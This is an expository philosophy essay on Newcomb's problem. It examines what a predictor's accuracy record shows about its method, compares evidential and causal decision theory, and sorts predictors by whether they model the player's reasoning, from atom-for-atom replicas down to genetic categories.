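# What a Predictor's Accuracy Shows About How It Predicts: Track Records and Modelling in Newcomb's Problem

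## Newcomb's problem and what it says about the predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A player may take one box or two. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the player's choice, and the contents of one box depend on that prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Philosophers still disagree about what the player should do. Part of the disagreement is about the predictor, because Nozick describes how accurate it has been but not how it makes its predictions.

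### The 1969 specification

One box holds $1,000. The other, the opaque box, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the player chooses, a being that later writers call the predictor forecasts the choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The player then chooses. The player knows these rules, the predictor knows that the player knows them, and so on. In Nozick's version both boxes were closed. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 visible to simplify the explanation, which doesn't change the structure of the problem.

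| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor makes a prediction and fills the boxes, and then the player chooses. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, illustrates this order with two rooms. The predictor examines the player in the first room and fills the boxes, and the player then goes into the second with pencil, paper and plenty of time to think. Neal regards this thinking time as essential, because deliberation before the boxes were filled might influence the prediction in an ordinary way.

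Nozick also excludes influence that runs backward in time, so the player's decision does not help explain the predictor's forecast. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig 1987) quotes his remark that if the predictor works by looking into the future, "then there is no problem" and the player should take only the opaque box. Such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching the player's hands. In this one case, Nozick does let the predictor's method determine what the player should do. The timing of the money matters less to him. The predictor could make its forecast, wait for the player to choose, and put the million in afterwards based on the earlier forecast. Nozick's main concern is whether the choice influences what the box holds, and in that variant it still does not.

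Under a further clause, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomise, for instance by flipping a coin. A player who flips a coin as expected therefore gets either $0 or $1,000, an average of $500. Other versions are more generous to players who randomise. In the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's version, the predictor works out the probability p that the player will one-box and fills the box with that same probability. The player's expected winnings are then $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which is $500,500 for a fair coin and highest when p is 1.

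Nozick's clause does require the predictor to foresee the method a player will use to decide, as well as what the player will take. That is perhaps as close as the specification comes to requiring insight into anyone's deliberation, but it isn't very close, because a predictor could learn which sorts of people flip coins without following anyone's reasoning.

### The record, and the missing method

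Nozick asks his reader to have "enormous confidence" in the predictor and gives reasons for it. The predictor has often forecast the player's own choices correctly and, so far as the player knows, has never been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people, many of them similar to the player, in this same game. The player is meant to conclude that the present forecast is almost certainly correct. Later in the essay, as Craig reports, Nozick makes the record more specific. Everyone who took only the opaque box got the million, and all the "shrewdies" who took both ended up with $1,000. An onlooker could sensibly bet, at high odds, that the next person to take both boxes will also get only $1,000.

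Nozick gives neither the number of past games nor the predictor's error rate. The evidence covers the player's own past choices in other situations and other people's past choices in this game, but Nozick mentions no earlier game by the same player. Any confidence about this player in this game has to be extrapolated from one or the other, and how safe that is depends on how the predictor works.

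Nozick says almost nothing about how the predictor predicts. He says only that one might tell a science-fiction story about a friendly being from another planet with advanced technology. His restatement in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column for March 1974, goes a little further. The predictor could be a graduate student from another planet who is testing a theory of human psychology and measures the players' brains before forecasting. Or, Nozick adds in brackets, it could be God. He offers both only as things to imagine. The same unbroken run of successes would fit either predictor, but they predict in very different ways. The student works from facts about the player's brain that hold before the choice. God, as Craig understands the case, simply knows what the player will do, and Craig thinks one-boxing is then the only rational choice.

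Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but later writers have mostly given figures for its accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright's predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Neither source explains how the predictor works. Some writers do give a method, or part of one. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of that collection, an evil genius scans the player's brain several years before the choice. The teaching page *Newcomb's Paradox* lets readers choose between God, an alien intelligence and a supercomputer that probes brains.

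A scan, though, only provides data. The predictor might use it to work through the player's reasoning step by step, or it might look up one measurement in a table of past players. Neal also objects to definitions of the problem in which the predictor examines a "brain state", because they restrict the predictor unduly and because examining a brain is not enough by itself for highly reliable prediction. His own list of what a predictor might consult includes details of the brain, height, head size, course grades and place of birth. He rules out only a being that sees the future directly.

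From the start, readers have made their own assumptions about how the predictor works. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, and most of the rest called the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Nozick does not specify whether the predictor made its forecast before or after the chooser began thinking about the problem, and some correspondents said that their choice would depend on this. If the forecast came first, they would take both boxes, since the predictor could not have had access to any of their deliberation.

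### Two arguments with numbers

Write R for the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right given the choice the player makes, and assume that it is the same for both choices. (There are other things "accurate" could mean.) Evidential decision theory, or EDT, tells an agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. News that the player has one-boxed makes it likely, to degree R, that the million is there. The two acts are then worth:

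- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The two values are equal, at $500,500, when R is 0.5005, and EDT favours one-boxing when R is higher. The calculation treats the value of money as proportional to its amount, and Nozick notes that the cutoff would otherwise be different.

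The cutoff is low because the guaranteed $1,000 is small compared with the million. In general, the cutoff is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so a $100,000 box would raise it to 0.55. With Nozick's amounts, the two theories recommend different choices even if the predictor is barely better than chance. This weakens the inference that a predictor in Newcomb's problem must be able to read minds. Neal argues further that someone could stage a genuine Newcomb problem with present-day means, provided the predictions don't have to be nearly perfect.

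The case for two-boxing does not depend on the value of R. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, while taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If the million is not there, taking both yields $1,000, while taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each case, so decision theorists say that it dominates. Nozick supports this argument by imagining a helper who can see into the opaque box through its transparent far side. Whatever the helper sees, they will hope that the player takes both boxes.

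Causal decision theory (CDT) turns this into a general rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Let q be the player's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. If the predictor has R = 0.9, a player who fully expects to two-box will set q at 0.1 and compare $100,000 with $101,000, while a player who fully expects to one-box will set q at 0.9 and compare $900,000 with $901,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in both cases, and the difference is the same however accurate the predictor is.

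As Nozick stresses in Gardner's column, two-boxers of this kind expect to leave with $1,000 and still think two-boxing is right. One of the letters he discusses there, from the economist William Bamberger, expresses their objection to one-boxing well. Bamberger wrote that the one-boxer compares the average takings of people who choose one box with those of people who choose two, when the question is what a given individual would get from each choice. A track record lists what different people chose and received. The two camps dispute whether it also shows what one person would have received by choosing otherwise.

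### Correlation through a common cause

Nozick replied to the one-boxer's calculation with a case where the same form of calculation leads to an absurd conclusion. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and slightly prefers graduate school. Craig assigns utilities of 100 to an academic life without the disease and −20 to one with it, and 95 and −25 to a life in baseball, so graduate school is better by 5 whether or not the son has the disease.

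Suppose that the choice of career is a 90 per cent reliable sign of the gene. Under the EDT weighting used above, graduate school has an expected utility of −8 and baseball 83. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball on that ground, since the son's career does not affect who his father was.

The standard example is the smoking lesion. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often than non-smokers, even though smoking does not cause it. The lesion is a common cause, meaning an earlier fact that influences both smoking and cancer. It also screens off smoking from cancer, which means that once people know whether they have the lesion, they learn nothing more about their risk from the fact that they smoke.

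Schmidtz and Wright tell the story with a defective gene and credit the hypothesis to Fisher. In their comparison with Newcomb's problem, avoiding cancer corresponds to the million and the pleasure of smoking to the thousand. CDT recommends smoking. EDT in its simplest form recommends abstaining, though its defenders reply that the craving is already evidence of the gene and that smoking adds no further evidence.

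In Newcomb's problem, the counterpart of the lesion is some earlier state of the player that shapes both the forecast and the choice. Nozick suggested in a note to the 1969 essay that the player's initial state partly explains both the act and what is in the box. If he is right, that accounts for the correlation but doesn't show how the predictor works, because a predictor could detect such a state by following the player's reasoning or by reading a form with the player's age and birthplace on it. In the smoking story, the correlation between act and outcome can be as strong as one likes, even though nobody predicts anything and nothing represents the smoker's deliberation.

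Not everyone grants that the player knows there is only a common cause. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they were sure that their choice had no influence on the contents, but they would take one if they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000. That seems reasonable for someone who has only the record to go on. It is less clear that it answers Nozick, who stipulates that the choice has no influence, or Neal, whose players have strong enough evidence about the setup to ignore the chance that they are mistaken.

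### Three separate questions

How the predictor succeeds and what its track record shows about its method are different questions that are easy to confuse. The first is a matter of fact about some process, which could be a brain scan, a questionnaire, foreknowledge or a long run of luck. The track record may not reveal which process it is, since a person could know every entry and still be unable to tell whether the predictor is the visiting graduate student or God.

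How the predictor works may also affect what the player should choose. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it makes no difference whether the predictor used a scan or a questionnaire, as long as the choice has no influence on the box. Neal defends CDT and two-boxes against ordinary predictors, but argues that CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor simulates the player's thoughts, since the player may then be the simulation. In functional decision theory, a more recent rival to both EDT and CDT, the choice depends on whether the predictor ran the same decision procedure that the player is running.

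## What it means for the predictor to be accurate

A predictor that is "right 90 per cent of the time" could be accurate in several senses. Its overall hit rate is the share of all its past forecasts that came true, and the 90 per cent may be only that. Its accuracy for each choice is the share of one-boxers, and separately of two-boxers, whose choice it foresaw. A player facing the choice needs a third figure, the probability that the forecast about them is right, given the choice they make and everything they know about themselves. The R in EDT's calculation is accuracy for each choice, and a player who relies on it assumes that it also holds in their own case.

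### The same hit rate from different predictors

Suppose 100 people play, and 10 take one box and 90 take two. A predictor that forecasts "two boxes" every time is right about all 90 two-boxers and wrong about all 10 one-boxers. It never puts the million in the opaque box, so the one-boxers all leave with nothing and the two-boxers with $1,000. Other predictors could reach the same 90 per cent accuracy in quite different ways.

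| Predictor | One-boxers foreseen | Two-boxers foreseen | Hit rate | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts two boxes | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Equally accurate for both choices | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Errs only about two-boxers | 10 of 10 | 80 of 90 | 90% | $1,000,000 | $112,111 |

Let R₁ be the predictor's accuracy with one-boxers and R₂ its accuracy with two-boxers. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth R₁ × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − R₂) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more when R₁ + R₂ is greater than 1.001, which gives the familiar cutoff of 0.5005 if the two accuracies are equal. A predictor that ignores the player, whether it repeats one forecast or flips a coin, has R₁ + R₂ of exactly 1. Its overall hit rate can still be very high if nearly everyone chooses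 the same way.

Isaac Levi based an objection on this gap in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted in a 1978 collection). He argued that high reliability leaves the problem underdetermined because it does not fix the probabilities that EDT needs. Neal takes Levi to mean the overall hit rate by "reliability". Clark and Shackel (2006), in *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem*, report a subtler version of the objection. Even if most people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, and most people whom it expects to two-box do so, it doesn't follow that the predictor is usually right about the people who one-box.

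Someone who knew only that each kind of forecast is 90 per cent reliable could not tell whether EDT recommends one box or two. Suppose 100,000 people play. The predictor expects 10 of them to one-box, and 9 do. It expects the other 99,990 to two-box, and 89,991 do. Both kinds of forecast are right 90 per cent of the time. Yet only 9 of the 10,008 people who took one box found the million, so one-boxers averaged about $899, while two-boxers averaged about $1,011.

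Neal quotes a 2018 recollection by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first saw nothing puzzling in a 90 per cent success rate. He thought almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90 per cent accurate by forecasting two boxes for everyone. He adds that he was "of course factually mistaken" about what people choose. If the 126 of Gardner's correspondents who picked a side had acted as they wrote, always forecasting two boxes would have been correct for about 29 per cent of them.

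The predictor Stalnaker imagined is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. His *Letter to David Lewis*, dated May 1972, recommends taking both boxes and then betting that the million is not there. It adds that if the player had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet on getting the million, although the different choice would have changed only "the fair betting odds, not the facts". That second bet makes sense only if the predictor is accurate about one-boxers as well. If the predictor forecast two boxes for everyone, a one-boxer who made the bet would lose it every time.

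The usual reply to Levi is to stipulate how accurate the predictor is for each choice. Neal calls this the natural reading, since it concerns the predictor's skill and not how many people prefer each option. Many writers stipulate this without saying so. Schmidtz and Wright describe a predictor that is correct 90 per cent of the time, then express its accuracy as a probability of each forecast given each act. The second statement is stronger than the first, which is harmless so long as the reader notices.

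Nicholas Rescher calculated the value of each choice in two ways, got opposite recommendations, and concluded that the probabilities might not be well defined. Clark and Shackel reply that his calculations use p for two different probabilities. In one, p is the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. In the other, p is the probability that the predictor forecast two boxes, again whichever choice the player makes. These assumptions conflict if the predictor is right more often than wrong. Suppose the probability of a one-box forecast, f, is the same for both kinds of player. Then the accuracy for one-boxers, R₁, is f and the accuracy for two-boxers, R₂, is 1 − f, which are equal only if both are one half. A predictor with equal accuracies above one half must therefore make forecasts that vary with what people go on to choose.

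I think the stipulation answers Levi decisively as far as the arithmetic goes, but it requires more of the evidence, because a record in which nobody one-boxed contains no information about R₁. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, make a related point against an objector who wants to define the problem by four probabilities alone, with the million likely given one-boxing and unlikely given two-boxing, and an empty box the reverse. They reply that a probability given one-boxing is undefined unless one-boxing has a probability above zero. They also argue that a rational player could give it such a probability only by already accepting the four probability statements, and conclude that the problem is ill-formed. Few readers will want to accept this further argument. Neal avoids the difficulty by requiring a population that includes people who make each choice. He points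 out that perfectly rational players would all choose alike, so predicting them would be trivial.

### From other players to this one

Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate for each choice. A player still has to decide whether that figure applies to them. A frequency gives a probability for an individual only relative to some group, and each player belongs to many groups. The predictor may do well with some of these and badly with others. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For example, a player might be a Parisian, a former soldier and a person with a headache, and the predictor's record with all past players may differ from its record with any of these groups.

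Neal makes the step from others to oneself an explicit condition of the problem. Let B stand for everything the player knows that might bear on how predictable they are. Then a genuine Newcomb problem requires that

Pr(forecast is right | player one-boxes, B) = Pr(forecast is right | player two-boxes, B) = R

B includes the player's private history, such as having hated a decision theory course, and the progress of their thinking, such as an early leaning toward one box or a sudden memory of Nozick's arguments. It also includes whatever they know about the predictor's method. None of this must rationally move the probability away from R, or, in realistic cases, move it by more than a small margin. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, who states the same requirement by saying that the player has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from the others who face the problem.

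A predictor can be equally accurate for both choices and still fail this condition. Neal imagines that every player randomises. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor always identifies which half a player is in. It forecasts one box for the first half and two for the second, so it is right 80 per cent of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers. But a player who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can work out that the forecast was one box. For this player, the forecast is certain to be right if they end up taking one box and certain to be wrong if they end up taking two.

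Very high accuracy leaves less room for exceptions. Neal says that with a 90 per cent predictor, you might suppose that you have some unusual characteristic, shared by fewer than 10 per cent of people, and that the general figure is irrelevant to you. It is harder to believe that you belong to a special 0.01 per cent. If R is the predictor's accuracy with all one-boxers, and a group makes up a share u of them, its accuracy with that group is at least 1 − (1 − R)/u, since its errors there cannot outnumber its errors overall. For a group of one in five, R = 0.7 guarantees nothing, because the bound is below zero, and R = 0.9 guarantees only 0.5. With R = 0.9999, the predictor's accuracy is at least 0.99 even for a group of one in a hundred.

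*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019), which argues for one-boxing, unintentionally gives an example of a player who knows too much. It opens with a game show in which Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins the million, while the second contestant's classmates scoff at the parent for passing up $1,000. The second contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. When the host asks whether Cassandra brought this up, she says it was the only question Cassandra asked. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

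As Neal points out, this student can work out what is in her box before she chooses. She knows that Cassandra had no other information to use, and she has just heard what philosophy students think of one-boxers, so Cassandra must have forecast that she would take both boxes. If she took only one, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong, whatever Cassandra's general record. She is in effect in the position of someone who can see into both boxes, and Neal says defenders of EDT and of CDT widely agree that such a person should take both. Cassandra always forecasts two boxes for philosophy students, so she is 99 per cent accurate with them if 99 per cent of them two-box.

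Neal tries to repair the story by making the student new to philosophy and ignorant of her classmates' views. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is a sample of what philosophy students do, and so it is evidence of what Cassandra forecast. But if she also used to be a military intelligence officer, Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting former intelligence officers, who are too few to affect the figure. A student who thinks her old career sets her apart can't simply apply the 99 per cent to herself.

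### How much private knowledge matters

Neal works out how much a player's confidence should change in a simple case with R = 0.7. The predictor sorts players into two groups and forecasts from how often each group one-boxes. Players also fall into two private groups that the predictor does not use, such as those who got a headache while deliberating and those who did not. The player knows which groups they are in and how large the groups are, but not how often people in each of the four combinations take one box. The player first treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, rules out rates that would make an accuracy of 0.7 impossible, and then counts their own choice as evidence about people like themselves.

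When the predictor's two groups are equal in size, the forecast is equally likely to be right, to within simulation error, whether the player takes one box or two.

| Sizes of the private groups | Player in the larger group | Player in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.735 | 0.562 |

The predictor's forecast depends on the average behaviour of everyone in its group. Players whose private type makes up 80 per cent of that group therefore learn much more about the forecast from their own choice than players from the other 20 per cent. The probability that the forecast is correct is 0.735 for the larger type and 0.562 for the smaller. Weighted by the sizes of the types, these average to 0.70, the overall accuracy, which never changes. If the two types are equally common, their positions are symmetrical, and knowing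 one's type is no help. The sizes of the predictor's own groups matter in the same way. If these are 70 and 30 per cent and the private types are equally common, players in the larger group should put the probability of a correct forecast at about 0.726 and players in the smaller one at about 0.640.

A probability of 0.562 does not meet the condition that it equal R, but EDT and CDT still disagree. For a player in the rare group, EDT values one-boxing at $562,000 and two-boxing at $439,000. EDT would still narrowly favour one-boxing if the open box held $100,000.

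These numbers come from assumed starting beliefs, not data about people, and other beliefs give more uneven results. In one of Neal's examples, the player is in a group that makes up a fifth of the population and expects two-boxing to be the more common choice. This player should think the forecast is right with probability 0.769 after taking one box, but only 0.287 after taking two. The two figures add up to 1.056, which is still above 1.001, so EDT recommends taking one box. A real player knows far more than two facts about themselves. Neal suggests that a predictor could reduce the effect of this knowledge by keeping its categories secret, or by using narrow ones in which apparently unusual traits are common. He acknowledges that whether this would work with actual people is an empirical question.

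### An inclination the player can feel

A separate literature discusses players who know their own initial leaning. Suppose that half of all players initially lean toward one box and half toward two, and that 90 per cent of each half end up choosing as they first leaned. The predictor detects the leaning and forecasts accordingly, so it is right about 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers. A player who knows how the predictor works and notices a leaning toward one box can infer that the million is in the opaque box. A player who notices the opposite leaning can infer that the box is empty. In both cases the leaning screens off the choice from the forecast, so the final choice gives the player no further evidence about what the box contains. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

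This is the tickle defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The "tickle" is the smoker's craving in the smoking lesion story. The defence works only if the player can notice the relevant state. Stalnaker seems to have seen this already in his 1972 letter, where he specifies that a man wondering whether to smoke "has no independent way" to find out whether he has the nervous disposition in question. Ahmed concludes instead, more usefully in Neal's view, that someone who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, because EDT and CDT no longer disagree about it.

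Eells went further and argued that, for rational people, such a state must operate through beliefs and desires. A common cause could change what a rational person believes or wants, but not which decision rule they follow. Since people can be aware of their beliefs and desires, the choice would carry no extra information.

Neal replies that players also differ in their decision rules. Eells's argument works only if everyone involved has settled on the right decision theory; trying to be rational is not enough. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many people have not settled on the right one, whichever side is correct. In Neal's version of the lesion story, everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but does not cause it, and everyone wants to smoke. The lesion makes people more likely to adopt a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking in these circumstances. There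 is no special craving for the smoker to notice, so the decision to smoke really is bad news.

Ahmed had dismissed this possibility as absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking should also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them the two theories do not disagree. Neal accepts the objection where such people exist, so he stipulates that the facts are common knowledge. He admits that the resulting story is rather implausible. The possibility matters more for Newcomb's problem, where the rules already fix what players believe and want. Players can then differ mainly in how they reason from there, and Neal expects much of a predictor's skill to lie in anticipating that reasoning.

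The reply is a good one, though it seems to leave part of the tickle defence intact. A player may discover which rule they follow before they finish deliberating. A committed causal decision theorist knows that they will take both boxes and can guess the forecast from that, so the act itself gives them little new evidence, whereas someone still undecided between the theories may only find out which rule they follow by choosing. How much the act adds therefore depends on when players learn this about themselves, which philosophers have studied with models in which beliefs and inclinations change step by step during deliberation. Some have used these models against the tickle defence. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the defence can succeed on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, and describes his proposal as modest.

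### How much a clean record can support

Even a player who is typical in every respect has only a finite record to go on. If a predictor errs at a rate e and its errors are independent, the probability of n correct forecasts in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A predictor with a higher error rate would produce a faultless record of n forecasts less than one time in twenty, so such a record supports, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate of no more than roughly 3/n.

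The 100 successes of Yudkowsky's Omega put its error rate below about 3 per cent, which is consistent with both perfection and an accuracy of 0.97. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an encyclopedia-style introduction, calls Omega an excellent predictor and assumes 67 earlier runs to quantify this. If Omega made no mistakes in those runs, its error rate would be below about 4.5 per cent. Supporting R = 0.9999 this way would take about 30,000 forecasts without a mistake.

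Only forecasts about the relevant people count toward n. If one player in ten takes one box, then 1,000 games without a wrong forecast include 100 one-boxers. These results limit the error rate to about 0.33 per cent for two-boxers but only to 3 per cent for one-boxers, and establishing R₁ = 0.9999 would take about 300,000 games. A player who thinks that only forecasts about the fifth of people who share some private trait are relevant would need 1.5 million. Very little evidence is needed for EDT and CDT to disagree, since correct forecasts for five one-boxers and five two-boxers put each accuracy above 0.549 at the same level of confidence.

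The bound also assumes that whatever produced the past successes will keep working. Viger and colleagues explicitly assume that the success of their predictor, Cassandra, is no accident. If it came from lucky guesses, they would take both boxes, since past luck would be no guide to the present forecast. They don't claim to know what Cassandra relies on, but mention philosophy courses, brain scans and the number of a contestant's children as possibilities. They infer only that there must be signs of what a player will choose, which Cassandra can detect even if the player can't.

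## What counts as modelling an agent's reasoning

A predictor models an agent's reasoning when it predicts the agent's decision by representing the steps that lead to it. A sufficiently detailed brain scan might let Cassandra do this by working through a contestant's thinking about the boxes in advance. She might instead forecast the choice from the number of the contestant's children, but that number is the same however the contestant thinks about the boxes.

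A predictor models an agent's reasoning if its prediction depends on a representation of that reasoning, so that a different conclusion would have led to a different prediction. For example, two players might have the same age, upbringing and first inclination, but one accepts the argument that the boxes' contents are already fixed and takes both boxes, while the other rejects the argument at its last step and takes only one. A predictor that models their reasoning predicts a different choice for each, and some part of its procedure corresponds to the step where they diverge.

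Comparing two players also avoids a puzzle about programs. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, so it is impossible for the same program to have had a different output. Functional decision theory relies on subjunctive dependence, which involves supposing that it did. The test for modelling requires only a second program that differs from the first in some step.

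A lucky guess fails the test because it would have been the same whatever the player thought. A being that sees the future also fails. Its forecast would change with the player's reasoning, but only because it sees which box the player reaches for. A friend who has heard the player announce a decision fails for the same reason, since the friend can repeat the decision without knowing how the player reached it.

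A predictor can model an agent's reasoning without predicting accurately. Neal imagines an excellent simulation whose results a careless assistant sometimes mixes up when filling the boxes. The mix-ups lower the predictor's accuracy, but the simulation represents the player as well as before. Modelling also doesn't require anyone to understand the model or believe its result. In Lewis (1979), *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the million depends only on the outcome of a "potentially predictive process". A computer could signal a machine to put the money in the box without anyone having an opinion about what the player will do.

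Predictors range from those that copy the whole player to those that know a single fact about them.

| Method | What goes in | What the predictor works out | Is the reasoning represented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-for-atom replica | The player's entire physical state | What the replica chooses | Yes, every step |
| Detailed simulation | Fine measurements of the player's brain, body and surroundings | How the coming deliberation will go | Yes, as finely as the measurements allow |
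| Coarser model | How the player settles simple choices | What that way of choosing leads to here | Yes, but only the part that settles this choice |
| Proof | The text of the agent's program | Which choice follows from the text | Yes, through the program's structure |
| Earlier disposition | A leaning, habit or brain signal | The choice that usually goes with it | No |
| Gene or category | A gene variant or a nationality | The commoner choice among people who share it | No |

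### Replicas and simulations

Lewis calls simulation the predictive process "par excellence". To learn whether a player will take the thousand, the predictor makes a replica of the player, puts it in a replica of the situation and sees what it does. If the replica is an atom-for-atom copy, the predictor needs no knowledge of psychology, because each step in the player's thinking has a counterpart in the replica's.

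Lewis also allows replicas that need not look like the player, such as a working scale model at 1:148, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper. These copy the player through an isomorphism, a rule that pairs the player's states with the replica's so that changes in one match changes in the other. The match only has to hold in respects that matter to the decision, and even a poor replica can have some predictive power.

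Lewis adds that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two separated prisoners may each take $1,000, and each receives a million dollars only if the other declines the thousand. He concludes that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner is the predictive process.

The fellow prisoner may be a replica in Lewis's sense, but doesn't model anyone by the test above. Neal illustrates this with two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. If Sue's choice predicts Alice's, it predicts the choice of Mary, a third embezzler of the same type, equally well, so it isn't an individual prediction of Alice. If Alice had reasoned in a way unusual for her type, Sue would still have made the same choice. An atom-for-atom duplicate is different because it is copied from this particular player, and a player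 who thought differently would have produced a different duplicate.

A detailed simulation replaces the duplicate with a calculation. In Neal's description, the predictor measures the player's brain and body very finely, and must also know what is in the rooms the player will occupy. A pencil lead might break in the middle of a sum, or some old memory might surface, and either could change the choice. The predictor then runs the deliberation on a powerful computer, faster than real life, and fills the boxes before the player starts to think. If the computer were too slow, the predictor could in theory slow down time for the player with a strong gravitational field, a method Neal calls utterly impractical. (Whether such a simulation would be conscious is a separate matter.)

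Classical physics would set no limit on how exact the measurements could be, but quantum physics does set one. According to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, and Neal infers that a perfect simulation of a human being is impossible even in principle. A good simulation might still be possible if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a simulation could come close, but that for some players it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. A predictor might therefore run several simulations, each with some randomness, and predict the choice that most of them make.

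Software agents are the extreme case, because digital computers are designed to allow exact copying. A predictor could copy the agent's entire state, run the copy on a faster machine and see the decision before the original reaches it. Neal adds that the environment must be artificial too, because an original with a live video feed from the outside world could receive something the copy never saw and might then choose differently. Without such outside input, the prediction is perfect. Neal does not count this as the standard Newcomb problem, which concerns how human beings should choose, and he leaves open whether the right choice would be the same for an AI.

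### Modelling only the part that decides

A predictor only has to forecast whether the player will take one box or two, so it may be able to ignore most facts about the player. Nate Soares, one of the originators of functional decision theory, illustrates this with Omicron, the little sister of Yudkowsky's Omega. An exact copy of the player in the same surroundings would draw the same picture on a whiteboard as the player would. Omicron can't work out what that picture would be, but can easily work out whether the player will one-box.

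Omicron might know that the player treats the choice as a simple problem about money and always picks the act with the best expected effects. Omicron applies that rule to the two boxes and predicts that the player will take both. Her model meets the test for this part of the player's reasoning, because she would have made a different forecast if the player had followed a different rule, or had applied the rule differently in a way that she represents. If the player abandoned the rule halfway through because of a headache, Omicron would miss it, but a detailed simulation might not.

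How much of a person such a model must contain depends on how the person decides. Soares thinks that a small and fairly abstract procedure determines his own choice in Newcomb's problem. He grants that people who are still wavering use messier procedures, which respond to details of their personality and to arguments they have just heard, and that far more of the person therefore affects the choice.

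Aaronson sees less room for a shortcut. According to Neal, Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete", a term modelled on computational complexity jargon, because the choice could depend sensitively on the details of someone's memories and reactions. If so, predicting this one choice reliably could be as hard as predicting everything else the person does. The disagreement is partly empirical, and both may be right about different people. A colleague can probably predict what a committed causal decision theorist will do without knowing anything about their childhood, but a childhood memory could determine the choice of a student who first heard of the problem an hour ago.

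### Proving what a program will do

A person can sometimes tell what a program will output by reading it, without running it. Suppose a program does a billion steps of arithmetic, discards the result and then returns "one box". A reader who notices this can skip the arithmetic and still represent all the reasoning that affects the output, because only the last step affects it.

The same is possible with an agent that does use its computing power. Gary Drescher described a problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can simulate the predictor in full but the predictor can't simulate the agent. The predictor has only a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what is in the opaque box. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes, whether or not it has found the million there. The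 predictor can foresee that the agent will take both boxes without knowing how the agent's simulation will turn out, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a precise version, based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev, in which the agent and the predictor both search for mathematical proofs. The agent works in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor works in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and can check only proofs up to some fixed length. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

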